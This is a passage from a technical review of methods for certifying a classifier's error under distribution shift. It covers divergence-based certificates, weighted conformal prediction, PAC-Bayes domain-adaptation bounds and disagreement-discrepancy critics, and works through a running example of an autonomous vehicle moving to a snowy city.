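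Weber and colleagues calculated certificates with 99% confidence for an EfficientNet-B7 network on ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 on the small images of CIFAR-10, and two language models on text datasets. They describe the ImageNet result as the first non-vacuous certificate of its kind at that scale. The error bound in a non-vacuous certificate can still be high. If a classifier is wrong on 15% of source inputs, the formula gives an upper bound on target error of 26% at a radius of 0.1 and 54% at 0.3.

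They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for CIFAR-10 and a text dataset. The measured errors stayed within the certificates, with a clear gap. The gap nearly closed in another test, where low digits were green and high digits red in the training images, the colours were swapped in the test images, and the classifier relied on colour. If such a classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the swapped ones, and a tenth of the inputs have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.23, and both the true error and the bound (without sampling error) are 10%. A network that has learned a shortcut can therefore come close to the worst case without an adversary. In all these tests, the researchers knew the distance because they had constructed the shift.

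Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use the Wasserstein distance. They limit how far images may move on average under a chosen transformation, such as a change of colour balance. Before classifying an image, the system applies a random transformation of the same kind. Two images that differ slightly in colour then produce overlapping distributions of inputs, so the network's accuracy on them cannot differ much. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ and an average shift of ε, accuracy falls by at most

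erf(ε / (2√2 · σ))

where erf is the error function. In their colour transformation, a shift of 1 doubles or halves the intensity of one colour channel relative to the others. With σ = 10, an average shift of 1 costs at most 4 percentage points. To stay within the 0.37 points between the source limit and the 1% claim, the average shift could be at most about 0.09, a change of some 7% in one channel.

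Kumar and colleagues tested a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. For changes of hue, they rotated each image's hues by a random angle over the full circle, which removes all information about the original rotation. Certified accuracy was 87.9% at every radius. For colour shifts, they passed on one randomly chosen colour channel, and certified accuracy was 87.1% at every radius. The remaining error of 12% to 13% is the randomized network's error even without a shift, so the developers would have to repeat their source test on such a network.

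These certificates require each target image to be a transformed source image with the same label. Recolouring images of temperate streets does not turn them into images of northern ones, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future research.

More recent work has mainly improved the calculation of sensitivity, meaning how fast the loss can change as inputs move. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) combines an assumed radius with a sensitivity limit that developers compute from the network's parameters or obtain from a verification tool. *Concave Certificates* (2026) bounds worst-case risk for deep networks and also considers a radius that covers only the difference between a sample and its own source distribution. This radius shrinks as N^(−1/*n*), where N is the number of examples and *n* is the number of input dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, ten times as much data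 would reduce it by about 0.2%.

### Guarantees for sets of labels

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label and limits the probability that the set omits the correct one. The developers give each possible label a score, for instance 1 minus the classifier's confidence in it. They compute the correct label's score on each of *n* labelled scenes and take the ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest score as a threshold. For a new scene, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If all scenes come from the same distribution, the probability that the set omits the correct label is at most α.

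Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the classifier is 70% confident that a pedestrian is in the path. The scores are 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.7 for "clear", both below the threshold, so the set contains both labels. If the path is clear, the single answer "pedestrian" is wrong, but the set still includes the correct label. A system that always returned both labels would always include the correct one, but it would be useless because its output would never indicate whether the path is clear.

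Such sets can still support a safety argument. If the vehicle treats a two-label set as a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when the set leaves out the correct label. It will, however, sometimes brake unnecessarily. The developers can count the two-label sets on unlabelled northern scenes, but they would need labels to count errors.

For covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues introduced a weighted version in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration scene counts in proportion to its importance weight. The new scene's own weight goes to an infinite score, because its correct label is unknown:

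- share of calibration scene *i*: *w*(*x*_i) / [Σ *w*(*x*_j) + *w*(*x*)]
- share of the infinite score: *w*(*x*) / [Σ *w*(*x*_j) + *w*(*x*)]

The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. With 50 calibration scenes, one of them snowy, the weights from the running example add up to 15 + 49 × 0.714 = 50. For a new snowy scene, the infinite score has a share of 15/65, or 23%. The finite scores' shares then add up to 77%, short of the 90% required at α = 10%, so the set must contain both labels. For a new scene without snow, the infinite score's share is 1.4%. With all 10,000 labelled scenes, that share is 0.15% even for a snowy scene, so the developers could choose α = 1%.

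They would then have a 1% guarantee from the data they already hold, provided snow is equally difficult in both cities. But the 1% is an average over calibration samples, and a particular sample can give a higher rate. According to *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), weighting increases this variation because it reduces the effective sample size.

An assurance case needs a limit that holds with a stated confidence for the sample actually collected, which statisticians call a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. When the weights are known and bounded, rejection sampling can provide one. The developers keep each source scene with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. They would keep all 200 snowy scenes and about one in 21 of the others, and the resulting 667 scenes would serve as a random sample of northern scenes. For a 1% limit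 with 95% confidence, the sets could fail on at most two of the 667. The single answers would be wrong on about six, so the sets would have to contain both labels in at least four of those.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) gives an algorithm with this kind of guarantee for bounded shifts. In tests that changed the mix of image types in the DomainNet collection, the algorithm's sets stayed within the error limit, while those of several existing methods did not. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that PAC sets are uninformative if the developers know nothing about the shift beyond the covariate shift assumption.

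Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, combine prediction sets with a declared radius. They raise the threshold until the sets include the correct label with the required probability for every distribution whose divergence from the source is within that radius. For total variation, the adjustment is simple because the guaranteed probability falls by the radius, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) sets out. The developers could then allow a radius of less than 1%, compared with the 28% for snow.

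With a chi-squared radius of 4, prediction sets can be guaranteed to leave out the correct label in at most 1% of target scenes only if they do so in at most one source scene in 40,000. Establishing that source rate with 95% confidence takes about 120,000 labelled scenes with no such omissions. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes a similar restriction for monitors that predict whether a system will violate its specification. The amount of data, the permitted failure probability and the radius must be compatible, or no valid threshold exists.

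In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025) use two radii, one for small changes to all inputs and one for arbitrary changes to a few. When the radii are expressed in terms of scores, the method adds the first to the threshold and subtracts the second from the guaranteed probability. The researchers tested it on two standard image collections and on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with real shifts between camera locations. A score is a single number, so it is much easier to compare between cities than an image is. But the relevant score is that of the correct label, which the developers cannot compute without northern labels.

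### Where the radius comes from

In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), each method's threshold includes an allowance for sampling error and another for the shift. The calibration data determine the allowance for sampling error, but the allowance for the shift is the declared radius, so more source data cannot reduce it.

The developers might try to estimate the radius from unlabelled northern scenes. Weber and colleagues point out that this is possible in principle under covariate shift, but that estimating the Hellinger distance from realistic data remains largely an open problem. A domain classifier gives only a lower limit on the distance. Estimating a radius that covers concept shift would also require labels for the northern scenes.

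Past expansions may also indicate how large a shift to expect. Cauchois and colleagues estimate how much future data are likely to shift, and prove that their estimators are consistent, meaning that they approach the right value as data accumulate. Their benchmarks include newly collected versions of the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets. A manufacturer could similarly use the largest shift found in earlier cities, but if all of those were temperate, they provide little information about the first snowy one.

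Otherwise the radius is a difficult engineering judgement. Few engineers could defend a Hellinger distance of 0.015 between two sets of images, even if they know winter roads well enough to defend the statement that at most 30% of scenes will be snowy.

### Monitoring a declared radius

Supporters of a declared radius could answer that an assurance case could treat it as an operating condition, like a maximum speed, rather than a forecast. The vehicles could report whether they remain within it, and the manufacturer would restrict their use if the distance exceeded the radius.

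The distance is hard to monitor. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, prove that no fixed number of samples is enough to distinguish two identical distributions from two that are far apart in chi-squared divergence. For example, a kind of scene with a probability of one in a million in the north and one in ten trillion in the temperate city adds 10 to the divergence, but a sample of 100,000 northern scenes has a 90% chance of containing none. Such a scene can raise the overall error by at most one in a million, so the breach would be harmless to the 1% claim, but the monitor still could not confirm that the divergence is within the declared radius.

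Total variation distance can be tested from samples, but the test needs many of them. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compares two tasks for a known reference distribution over *n* possible inputs. Deciding whether a second distribution is identical to the reference or far from it takes a number of samples proportional to √*n*. Deciding whether it is within one distance of the reference or beyond twice that distance takes a number proportional to *n*/log *n*. Checking that a target domain stays within a given radius is the second task, since no two cities are identical. Five greyscale pixels have 1.1 trillion possible combinations, so the first task would take about a million samples and the second about 40 billion, leaving out constants.

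Guarantees about rare failures require an even smaller radius. To guarantee at most one error in a million when the source error rate is half that, the chi-squared divergence can be at most about 0.0000005. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a paper on forecasting rare failures of AI agents, gives a related construction for the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance. Both can be arbitrarily small while the one-in-N worst outcome becomes worse by any chosen amount, if N is large enough.

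A practical monitor would count recorded conditions, such as snow. It could show that the shift has exceeded the radius, but a normal snow count would not rule out other differences. It would also be slow, because distinguishing a 2% share of snowy scenes from a 2.7% share takes about 3,000 independent scenes. At one scene per minute, that is more than two days, and a snowstorm could be over by then. The vehicles' own behaviour can also change which scenes they encounter.

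If the developers count snow anyway, they can put the count directly into the two binomial limits. Those limits support the 1% claim up to a snow share of about 8.4%, three times what the chi-squared radius allows. This assumes that snow is equally difficult in both cities, which the developers could test with a few hundred labelled snowy scenes from the north.

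## Experiments that compute the classical bounds for neural networks

The bounds calculated so far for the running example come from invented error counts. Computing them for trained networks takes a lot of work. Breitholtz and Johansson found that none of the 25 papers in their table had calculated its whole bound, though some had calculated single terms, generally for models simpler than neural networks. They therefore picked the most promising bounds and computed them for image classifiers.

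### Which bounds developers can compute

Only three of the bounds pass the first filter, which requires that developers can estimate every term without target labels when covariate shift and overlap hold. Most of the others contain the joint error λ or a variant of it. With overlap, developers could in principle estimate λ from reweighted source data, but they would have to train a classifier that does well in both domains and then bound its target error, which is the problem they started with.

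The other filter was tractability for neural networks. Sixteen bounds fail it, mainly those with a supremum over a class of classifiers, because a practical search over networks may find a value below the true supremum. Only two bounds pass both filters. Chao Zhang, Lei Zhang and Jieping Ye published one in 2012, but nobody can calculate its complexity measure for neural networks. The other, from *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015), uses PAC-Bayes theory, which works for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson used PAC-Bayes terms to rebuild the 2012 bound and the importance-weighting bound of Cortes and colleagues. For comparison, they added a fourth bound that needs target labels.

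### How PAC-Bayes works

PAC-Bayes theory gives an upper bound on the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution. The bound is larger the further training has moved that distribution. Computing it takes four steps.

1. The developers choose a *prior* π, a probability distribution over the network's parameters. They must do so without using the examples on which they will evaluate the bound.
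2. Training gives them a *posterior* ρ, usually a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters.
3. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of ln(ρ/π) over networks drawn from ρ. For two normal distributions with the same variance for every parameter, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance.
4. They draw networks from ρ and measure their average error ε̂ on *m* labelled examples.

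For any γ between 0 and 1 that the developers fix in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ:

average error of networks drawn from ρ ≤ ε̂ / γ + [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)*m*]

The theorem holds for every posterior at once, so developers can train on the same examples they use to evaluate the bound. But the penalty can be very large. One network in the experiments has about 977,000 parameters. If training moved each by one standard deviation of the prior, the divergence would be about 488,000. With 10,000 examples and γ = ½, the last term would be about 98, or 9,800%.

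A learned prior reduces the penalty. Breitholtz and Johansson trained the network for one epoch (one pass through the data) on a random part of the training data and centred the prior on the resulting parameters. They then trained it on all the data for five more epochs, centred the posterior on the new parameters, and evaluated the bound only on examples that had not influenced the prior. The two centres were close together, so the divergence was small. Without the second stage of training, the posterior would equal the prior and the bound would be a confidence limit from held-out examples, so learned priors work by bringing the calculation closer to an ordinary test.

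### Four ways to include the shift

For the importance-weighted bound, Breitholtz and Johansson divide the weighted loss by the largest weight *M*, so that it lies between 0 and 1 as the theorem requires. They apply the theorem and multiply the result by *M* again:

average target error ≤ ε̂_w / γ + *M* · [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)*m*]

*M* cancels in the first term but multiplies the whole penalty in the second. For a network with the errors of the running example and a divergence of only 100, the best choice of γ gives a bound of 3.0% without a shift. With the snow weights, whose maximum is 15, the bound at the best γ is 33%.

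*PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2018) compares pairs of classifiers drawn from the posterior. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever a pair disagrees. The average error is therefore ½*d* + *e*, where *d* is the probability that a random pair disagrees and *e* is the probability that both are wrong. Developers can measure *d* on unlabelled target inputs, but they need labels to measure *e*.

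The multiplicative bound replaces the target value of *e* with *M* times its source value. The additive bound adds half the difference in *d* between the domains, and the full difference in *e*, to the source error. Because *d* is an average over drawn pairs, computing it avoids the search for the worst pair that the HΔH-divergence requires. The fourth bound adds the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the source error and relies on the MMD's smoothness assumption.

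### Two mixed tasks

The experimenters built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by design. In one, networks had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which blends such digits with patches of photographs. The source received 11/12 of the MNIST zeros and 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros, and the MNIST-M share rose by a twelfth with each following digit. The target received the remaining images, so MNIST-M zeros are 11 times as frequent there as in the source.

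The other task was to recognize chest X-rays with no finding of disease. The source combined the CheXpert collection with a fifth of ChestX-ray14, and the target was the rest of ChestX-ray14. The source had 246,072 images and the target had 89,696, so the weight of a ChestX-ray14 image is 4 × 246,072 / 89,696, again about 11.

CheXpert images do not occur in the target, so their weight is zero. The weighted source error is therefore the error rate on about 22,400 labelled images from the target's own collection. In the running example, this would be like having about 900 labelled northern scenes among the 10,000 in the test set. The X-ray task shows how the penalty term behaves, but it cannot show that weighting can replace target labels.

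Breitholtz and Johansson used a small convolutional network, a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50, mostly on 32×32-pixel images. They assumed the importance weights were known exactly.

### Results

All four bounds were above 100% without learned priors. Learned priors made them much tighter, and some became informative:

| Bound | Does *M* multiply the penalty? | Does it need target labels? | Result with learned priors |
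|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | Yes | Tightest in both tasks |
| Importance-weighted | Yes | No | Close behind the additive bound |
| Multiplicative | Yes | No | Generally looser |
| MMD | No | No | Dominated at first by the distance between the images |

The importance-weighted bound was the tightest of those that can be computed without target labels. The multiplicative bound was looser because it applies the largest weight to every source error, including errors on inputs that are rarer in the target than in the source.

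Much of the weighted bound's success came from networks that had barely moved from the prior. As training continued, the divergence grew and the bounds rose. The network with the lowest bound was usually not the one with the lowest target error, so the experimenters concluded that the bounds do not indicate when to stop training. A developer might have to choose between a network with lower target error and one with a lower bound.

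The guarantee also covers only the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution. That average is 1% if, for example, one network in ten is wrong on 10% of scenes and the others are always right. Germain and colleagues note that a majority vote over the whole distribution is wrong at most twice as often as a randomly drawn network is on average. Developers who installed such a vote would therefore need a bound of 0.5% on the average error to claim that the vote is wrong on at most 1% of scenes.

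*PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues, 2022) reports the difference between the average error of the drawn networks and the error of the single network at the centre of the distribution. Summed over source and target, this difference was rarely above 4 percentage points. A difference of 4 points is small for many benchmarks, but it is four times the error rate in the developers' claim. Measuring the difference also requires target labels.

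### A frozen model needs no complexity term

PAC-Bayes theory was designed to evaluate learning procedures. Its bounds must hold for any network that training might produce, because the same examples can be used both to train the network and to test it. Germain and colleagues consider it a strength that the theory gives tight guarantees without a validation set.

The developers in the running example have a simpler task because they have finished training and the 10,000 test scenes had no influence on the parameters. The PAC-Bayes prior and posterior both put all their probability on the deployed network, so the divergence between them is zero. With the snow weights and γ fixed in advance at 0.7, the importance-weighted bound is 2.4%. It applies to the deployed network itself and lies between the 2.0% from the two binomial limits and the 2.8% from the general form by Cortes and colleagues.

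These experiments are therefore equally weak evidence for and against using weighted bounds in an assurance case. The vacuous results came largely from a penalty that does not apply to a frozen model. In the experiments with informative results, the experimenters knew the weights and had made the distributions overlap.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, computed certificates for both situations. For a network trained from scratch, they use a simple classifier that gives each image the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. The bound sums limits on three rates: how often the simple classifier is wrong on held-out parts of the training data, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network's answers change when training omits the held-out part. For a ResNet-18 on the small images of CIFAR-10, the bound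 was 8.0 percentage points above the test error. An ordinary 95% limit from the 10,000 labelled test images would be less than one point above the test error.

Their other certificates are for the nearest-neighbour rule itself, applied to frozen features. Using features from DINOv2, they certified an error of at most 23.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where the measured error was 20.9%. DINOv2 has 304 million parameters, but the formula does not include the parameter count. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, the certified limit was 43.0% and the measured error was 37.5%.

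The ImageNet-V2 certificate uses labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so it is a test on labelled target data, not an adaptation bound. Göring and colleagues attribute its wider margin to the harder setting, but the formula gives a margin of 5.5 points for 2,000 evaluation images and would give only about 2.6 points for 10,000. The two error rates are also a poor measure of the shift, because the classifier had fewer labelled neighbours available on the smaller set.

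The test set must stay out of training and selection, but limited reuse raises the error bound only modestly. *ShiftGuard* (2026) simultaneously certifies 315 rules for accepting or rejecting a classifier's answers, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among them. If the developers had chosen their classifier from 315 versions on the same 10,000 scenes, and the chosen one made 50 errors, the same division would raise the upper limit on its source error from 0.63% to about 0.81%. The certificates in *ShiftGuard* cover only images from the same source as the calibration data, and the paper cautions that "nothing in our experiments can verify the IID assumption" that calibration and test images are independent draws from one distribution.

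### Learned weights on natural shifts

For a frozen model, the remaining difficulty is the shift itself. Overlap is hard to defend for natural images. In *Towards practical and provable domain adaptation*, Breitholtz (2023) proposes requiring overlap only for extra information available during training, such as the box around an object. This would help if the box contained everything needed to determine the label, which a domain expert would have to judge. Breitholtz also suggests developing theory for images from a single type of sensor, a restriction a vehicle manufacturer could accept.

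Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, tested a weighted PAC-Bayes bound on shifts that nobody had constructed. Their data are tables, not images. One task was to predict which customers would accept a bank's telephone offer, with months 1–18 of the records as the source and months 25–33 as the target. The other five were to predict income from US census records after training in a different state. One small network made the predictions, and another learned the importance weights, which the researchers capped at 5. They repeated each task ten times and compared the bound with the error on labelled target data:

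| Task | Change in the share of positive labels | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, early to late months | 42 percentage points | 0% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
| New York to Vermont, Texas to Wyoming, California to New York | Almost none | 100% in each |

The nominal confidence was 95%, but the median coverage was 70%, below the 90% criterion the researchers had set beforehand. The median bound was 29.8%, far from vacuous, so the size of the bounds would not have made the failures obvious. In a simulation with known weights, by contrast, a version of the bound for all sample sizes held in all 100 repetitions.

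Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to a violation of the covariate shift assumption. The bank task supports this explanation, since its share of positive labels rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. But that share can also change under covariate shift, when inputs that usually have positive labels become more common. Capped or badly learned weights would also lower the bound. Without target labels, an assessor could not tell these causes apart or identify which of the six bounds had failed.

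The same experiments show that a high effective sample size can be misleading. Two standard methods for estimating density ratios, at their default settings, gave weights with an effective sample size of about 97% of the actual sample size. Enabe and Provasi explain that the figure was high because the methods had learned an almost constant weight, which amounts to no correction.

Distances between domains were also an unreliable guide in experiments by Sicilia and colleagues, who trained more than 12,000 models on image and text data. They estimated the HΔH-divergence and a version specific to the assessed model. The rank correlations with the difference between source and target error were 0.54 and 0.58 overall, but only 0.15 and 0.23 for digit images. Developers who used a similar distance to decide which northern cities' data to label first could therefore get the order badly wrong.

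Sicilia and colleagues had the target labels for their experiments, and they also found that one model could often fit both samples with almost no error. This supports the usual assumption that λ is small, though some of their tasks were exceptions.

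## Experiments that bound error from unlabelled target images

The developers in the running example have no target labels, no reliable weights for whole images and a distance-based error bound above 100%. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) propose a bound that uses only the data these developers have. It keeps the deployed classifier fixed, as the disparity discrepancy does, and replaces the unknown joint error λ with an assumption about the true labels.

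### The identity and the assumption

The *disagreement discrepancy* between two classifiers is how much more often they disagree in the target domain than in the source domain:

Δ(*h*, *g*) = ε_T(*h*, *g*) − ε_S(*h*, *g*)

Let *y*\* be the true labelling, which gives every image one correct label in either domain. The deployed classifier *h* is wrong exactly where it disagrees with *y*\*, so

ε_T(*h*) = ε_S(*h*) + Δ(*h*, *y*\*)

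If the two cities differ only in how often it snows, Δ(*h*, *y*\*) is 0.93% − 0.50%, or 0.43 percentage points. The developers cannot measure it, because they do not know *y*\* on northern scenes. They therefore train a *critic* *c*, a second model that agrees with *h* on source images and disagrees with it on target images as often as possible. They then assume that the true labelling produces no larger discrepancy than the critic does:

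Δ(*h*, *y*\*) ≤ Δ(*h*, *c*)

Under this assumption, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε̂_S(*h*) + Δ̂(*h*, *c*) + √[(*n*_S + 4*n*_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · *n*_S · *n*_T)]

The hats mark rates measured on *n*_S labelled source images and *n*_T unlabelled target images that the developers kept out of the critic's training. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which squares the range of each image's contribution to the sum. A source image can raise the sum by 1/*n*_S, if the critic repeats a mistake of the classifier, or lower it by 1/*n*_S, if the critic contradicts a correct answer. Its range is therefore 2/*n*_S, compared with 1/*n*_T for a target image, and squaring the 2 gives the factor of 4.

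The formula has no VC dimension term because both models are fixed before the measurement. The assumption only has to hold for the classifier being assessed, not for a whole hypothesis class.

As Rosenfeld and Garg point out, the assumption that Δ(*h*, *y*\*) ≤ Δ(*h*, *c*) is equivalent to the bound without its sampling term. That bound is ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + Δ(*h*, *c*). Substituting ε_T(*h*) = ε_S(*h*) + Δ(*h*, *y*\*) and subtracting ε_S(*h*) from both sides gives the assumption. Their theorem therefore deals with sampling error, and the rest of the bound is only as believable as the assumption.

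They defend it by appealing to simplicity. Suppose every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source data would imply a low target error for the classifier. Then, they argue, a low error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling. They add that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular classifier fail, whereas the critic is trained to do that.

### Training the critic

The critic is a linear classifier whose inputs are either the features from the frozen network's last hidden layer or the network's logits, the scores it gives to each class. Training requires no labels because the critic learns from the network's own predictions. Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out images.

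Disagreement is a yes-or-no quantity, so gradient-based training needs a smooth substitute. For agreement on source images, Rosenfeld and Garg use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For disagreement on target images they introduce

ℓ_dis = ln(1 + exp(*s*_y − *s̄*)) / ln 2

where *s*_y is the critic's score for the classifier's answer and *s̄* is the average of its scores for all other classes. The loss is small when the critic scores the classifier's answer well below the average of the alternatives.

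Choosing how flexible to make the critic is difficult. An unrestricted critic would make the bound as loose as the distance bounds, but one that is too restricted may miss the kind of error that the classifier makes. As Rosenfeld and Garg gave the critic fewer principal components of the features, the bounds became tighter and eventually invalid. Critics with too few components also trained more slowly and less steadily, and Rosenfeld and Garg turned this into a rough warning score that needs no target labels.

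### Results on 11 image collections

The tests covered 11 image collections, including images of everyday objects, satellite images from later years and images of tissue samples from other hospitals. Rosenfeld and Garg trained networks with five methods. Two of these, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, meaning they train the network to produce invariant features. "Ordinary training" below refers to the other three.

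For comparison, Rosenfeld and Garg computed four estimates of target accuracy that come without a guarantee:

- *Average confidence* takes the network's mean confidence in its own answers as its accuracy.
- *Difference of confidences* adds the drop in mean confidence between source and target to the source error.
- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) finds the confidence level below which the share of source images equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target images below the same level.
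- *Confidence optimal transport* (COT) calculates the smallest total change that would turn the network's target outputs into definite labels with the same frequencies as the source labels.

The mean gap in the table is the average difference between predicted and actual accuracy, in percentage points. Coverage is the share of cases in which the predicted error was at least as large as the true error. The critic bounds use δ = 0.01.

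| Method | Mean gap, ordinary training | Coverage, ordinary training | Mean gap, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 10.8 | 1.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% | 10.9 | 1.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.1 | 18.3% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
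| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |

With ordinary training, the critic on logits gave informative bounds that almost always held. The estimators were closer to the true accuracy on average but usually overestimated it. ATC's overestimates averaged 8.4 points.

ATC shows why confidence alone is a weak basis for a safety claim. In the running example, the developers would find the confidence level below which 50 of the 10,000 labelled scenes fall. If 900 of the 100,000 northern scenes fell below that level, the estimated error in the north would be 0.9%. This estimate is correct only if the north has as many confident mistakes as unconfident correct answers. The threshold is chosen so that these counts are equal in the source. If the classifier overlooked riders on kicksleds with 99% confidence, ATC would count none of those errors.

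Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to make the estimators more cautious by learning a fixed safety margin from all collections but one and applying it to the remaining one. With a margin intended to give 95% coverage, ATC reached 94.4% and its mean gap rose to 15.0 points, about the same as the critic's. But when it still failed, it overestimated accuracy by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic on logits.

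Newer estimators are still not accurate enough to support a claim of 1% error. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with an optimal-transport estimator that uses the class frequencies of the training data as its reference. Most of the transport estimator's errors are below 10 percentage points, but 10 points is ten times the error rate the developers want to claim. The reference is also fixed, so if pedestrians were in the path more often in the north than in the temperate training data, the estimator would count some of that difference as error, even for a perfect classifier.

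*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) instead looks for the distribution closest to the source that matches selected statistics of the target, which keeps the variance of the weights low. It reports target error estimates 30–70% better than those of earlier methods. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers have studied performance estimation mainly under strong assumptions about where a change originates. Images from the northern city could be affected by both more snow and a dirtier lens, so the developers would struggle to justify assuming a single cause.

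### Why domain-adversarial training breaks the assumption

Coverage for the critic on logits fell to 75% with domain-adversarial training, and Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted a problem there. Any critic can serve as a domain classifier by labelling an image "target" where it disagrees with the deployed classifier and "source" where it agrees. With equally many images from each domain, the accuracy of this domain classifier is

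(1 + Δ(*h*, *c*)) / 2

Domain-adversarial training pushes the accuracy of domain classifiers towards 50%, and so pushes the discrepancy of every available critic towards zero. If no domain classifier of this kind were right on more than 52% of images, no critic could have a discrepancy above 4 points, but the true error of the classifier being assessed could still be far higher.

In the small example by Zhao and colleagues, every critic that uses only the invariant feature has a discrepancy of zero. For a classifier with no source errors, the bound is therefore only the sampling term, even though the classifier is wrong on every target input.

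This failure is easier to anticipate than most because an assessor can check how the developers trained the network. The same formula applies to any other step that makes features from the two cities look alike, so the assessor should check for those steps too.

### Whether training finds the largest discrepancy

If the trained critic falls short of the largest possible discrepancy, the bound is too low, just as a badly trained domain classifier makes the estimated H-divergence too small. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the earlier training losses can cause this shortfall even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic.

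To maximize the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with the classifier wherever an input is more frequent in the target than in the source. With *K* classes, the critic that minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's loss disagrees only where the input is more than 2(*K* − 1)/*K* times as frequent. For ten classes this factor is 1.8, so the critic wrongly agrees on inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as frequent in the target. For two classes the factor is 1, which is the correct threshold.

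Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −ln(1 − *p*_y), where *p*_y is the critic's probability for the classifier's answer. They state that it is consistent for any number of classes, meaning that minimizing it also maximizes the true discrepancy. The proof appears to have a gap. For an input 1.2 times as frequent in the target, the loss is smallest when *p*_y is 1/2.2, or about 45%. With three classes, the critic could split the other 55% evenly, and the classifier's answer would still be its first choice. The critic would then minimize its loss but agree with the classifier where it should disagree. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that a critic agrees only when *p*_y exceeds one half.

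The new loss still worked better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. But with either loss, the bounds failed at rates above δ when δ was small. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below δ throughout.

Domain-adversarial models probably explain much of this difference, because the 2023 calibration check excluded them and the 130 combinations include them. Marchant and colleagues counted 13 failures among these models with the old loss and 6 with the new one. If the five training methods have equal shares, 52 of the 130 combinations are domain-adversarial, and 13 failures among 52 is 25%, the same rate as in 2023. The 13 and 6 failures are 10% and 4.6% of all 130 combinations. If the new calibration check pools all the models, these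 failures alone put the failure rate above a δ of 1%.

The bounds can also fail for ordinarily trained networks, as Marchant and colleagues found in a further experiment on 17 pairs of domains. For a shift between kinds of object in the Entity13 collection, the new loss gave a bound of 44.2%, below the true error of 46.5%. The old loss gave a valid bound of 48.4%, though these are single runs with several sources of randomness. The new loss gave a bound of 100% on 7 of the 17 pairs, including one from the iWildCam collection of wildlife photographs, where the true error was 26.5%.

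They then altered some target images to make the bound fail, changing each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness steps. When they altered half the images in a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set, the true error rose from 9.3% to 35.7%, while the bound stayed at about 28.5%. The test shows that a classifier's errors can almost quadruple without raising the discrepancy that the critic finds, although nobody is altering the images of the northern streets in this way.

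### Discounting the overlap

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tighten the bound with a different modification. They found that where the domains overlap, training the critic to both agree and disagree with the classifier on similar images makes the critic unnecessarily pessimistic. Their method trains a domain classifier and multiplies the disagreement loss on each target image by the estimated probability that the image comes from the target domain, so images typical of both domains count less.

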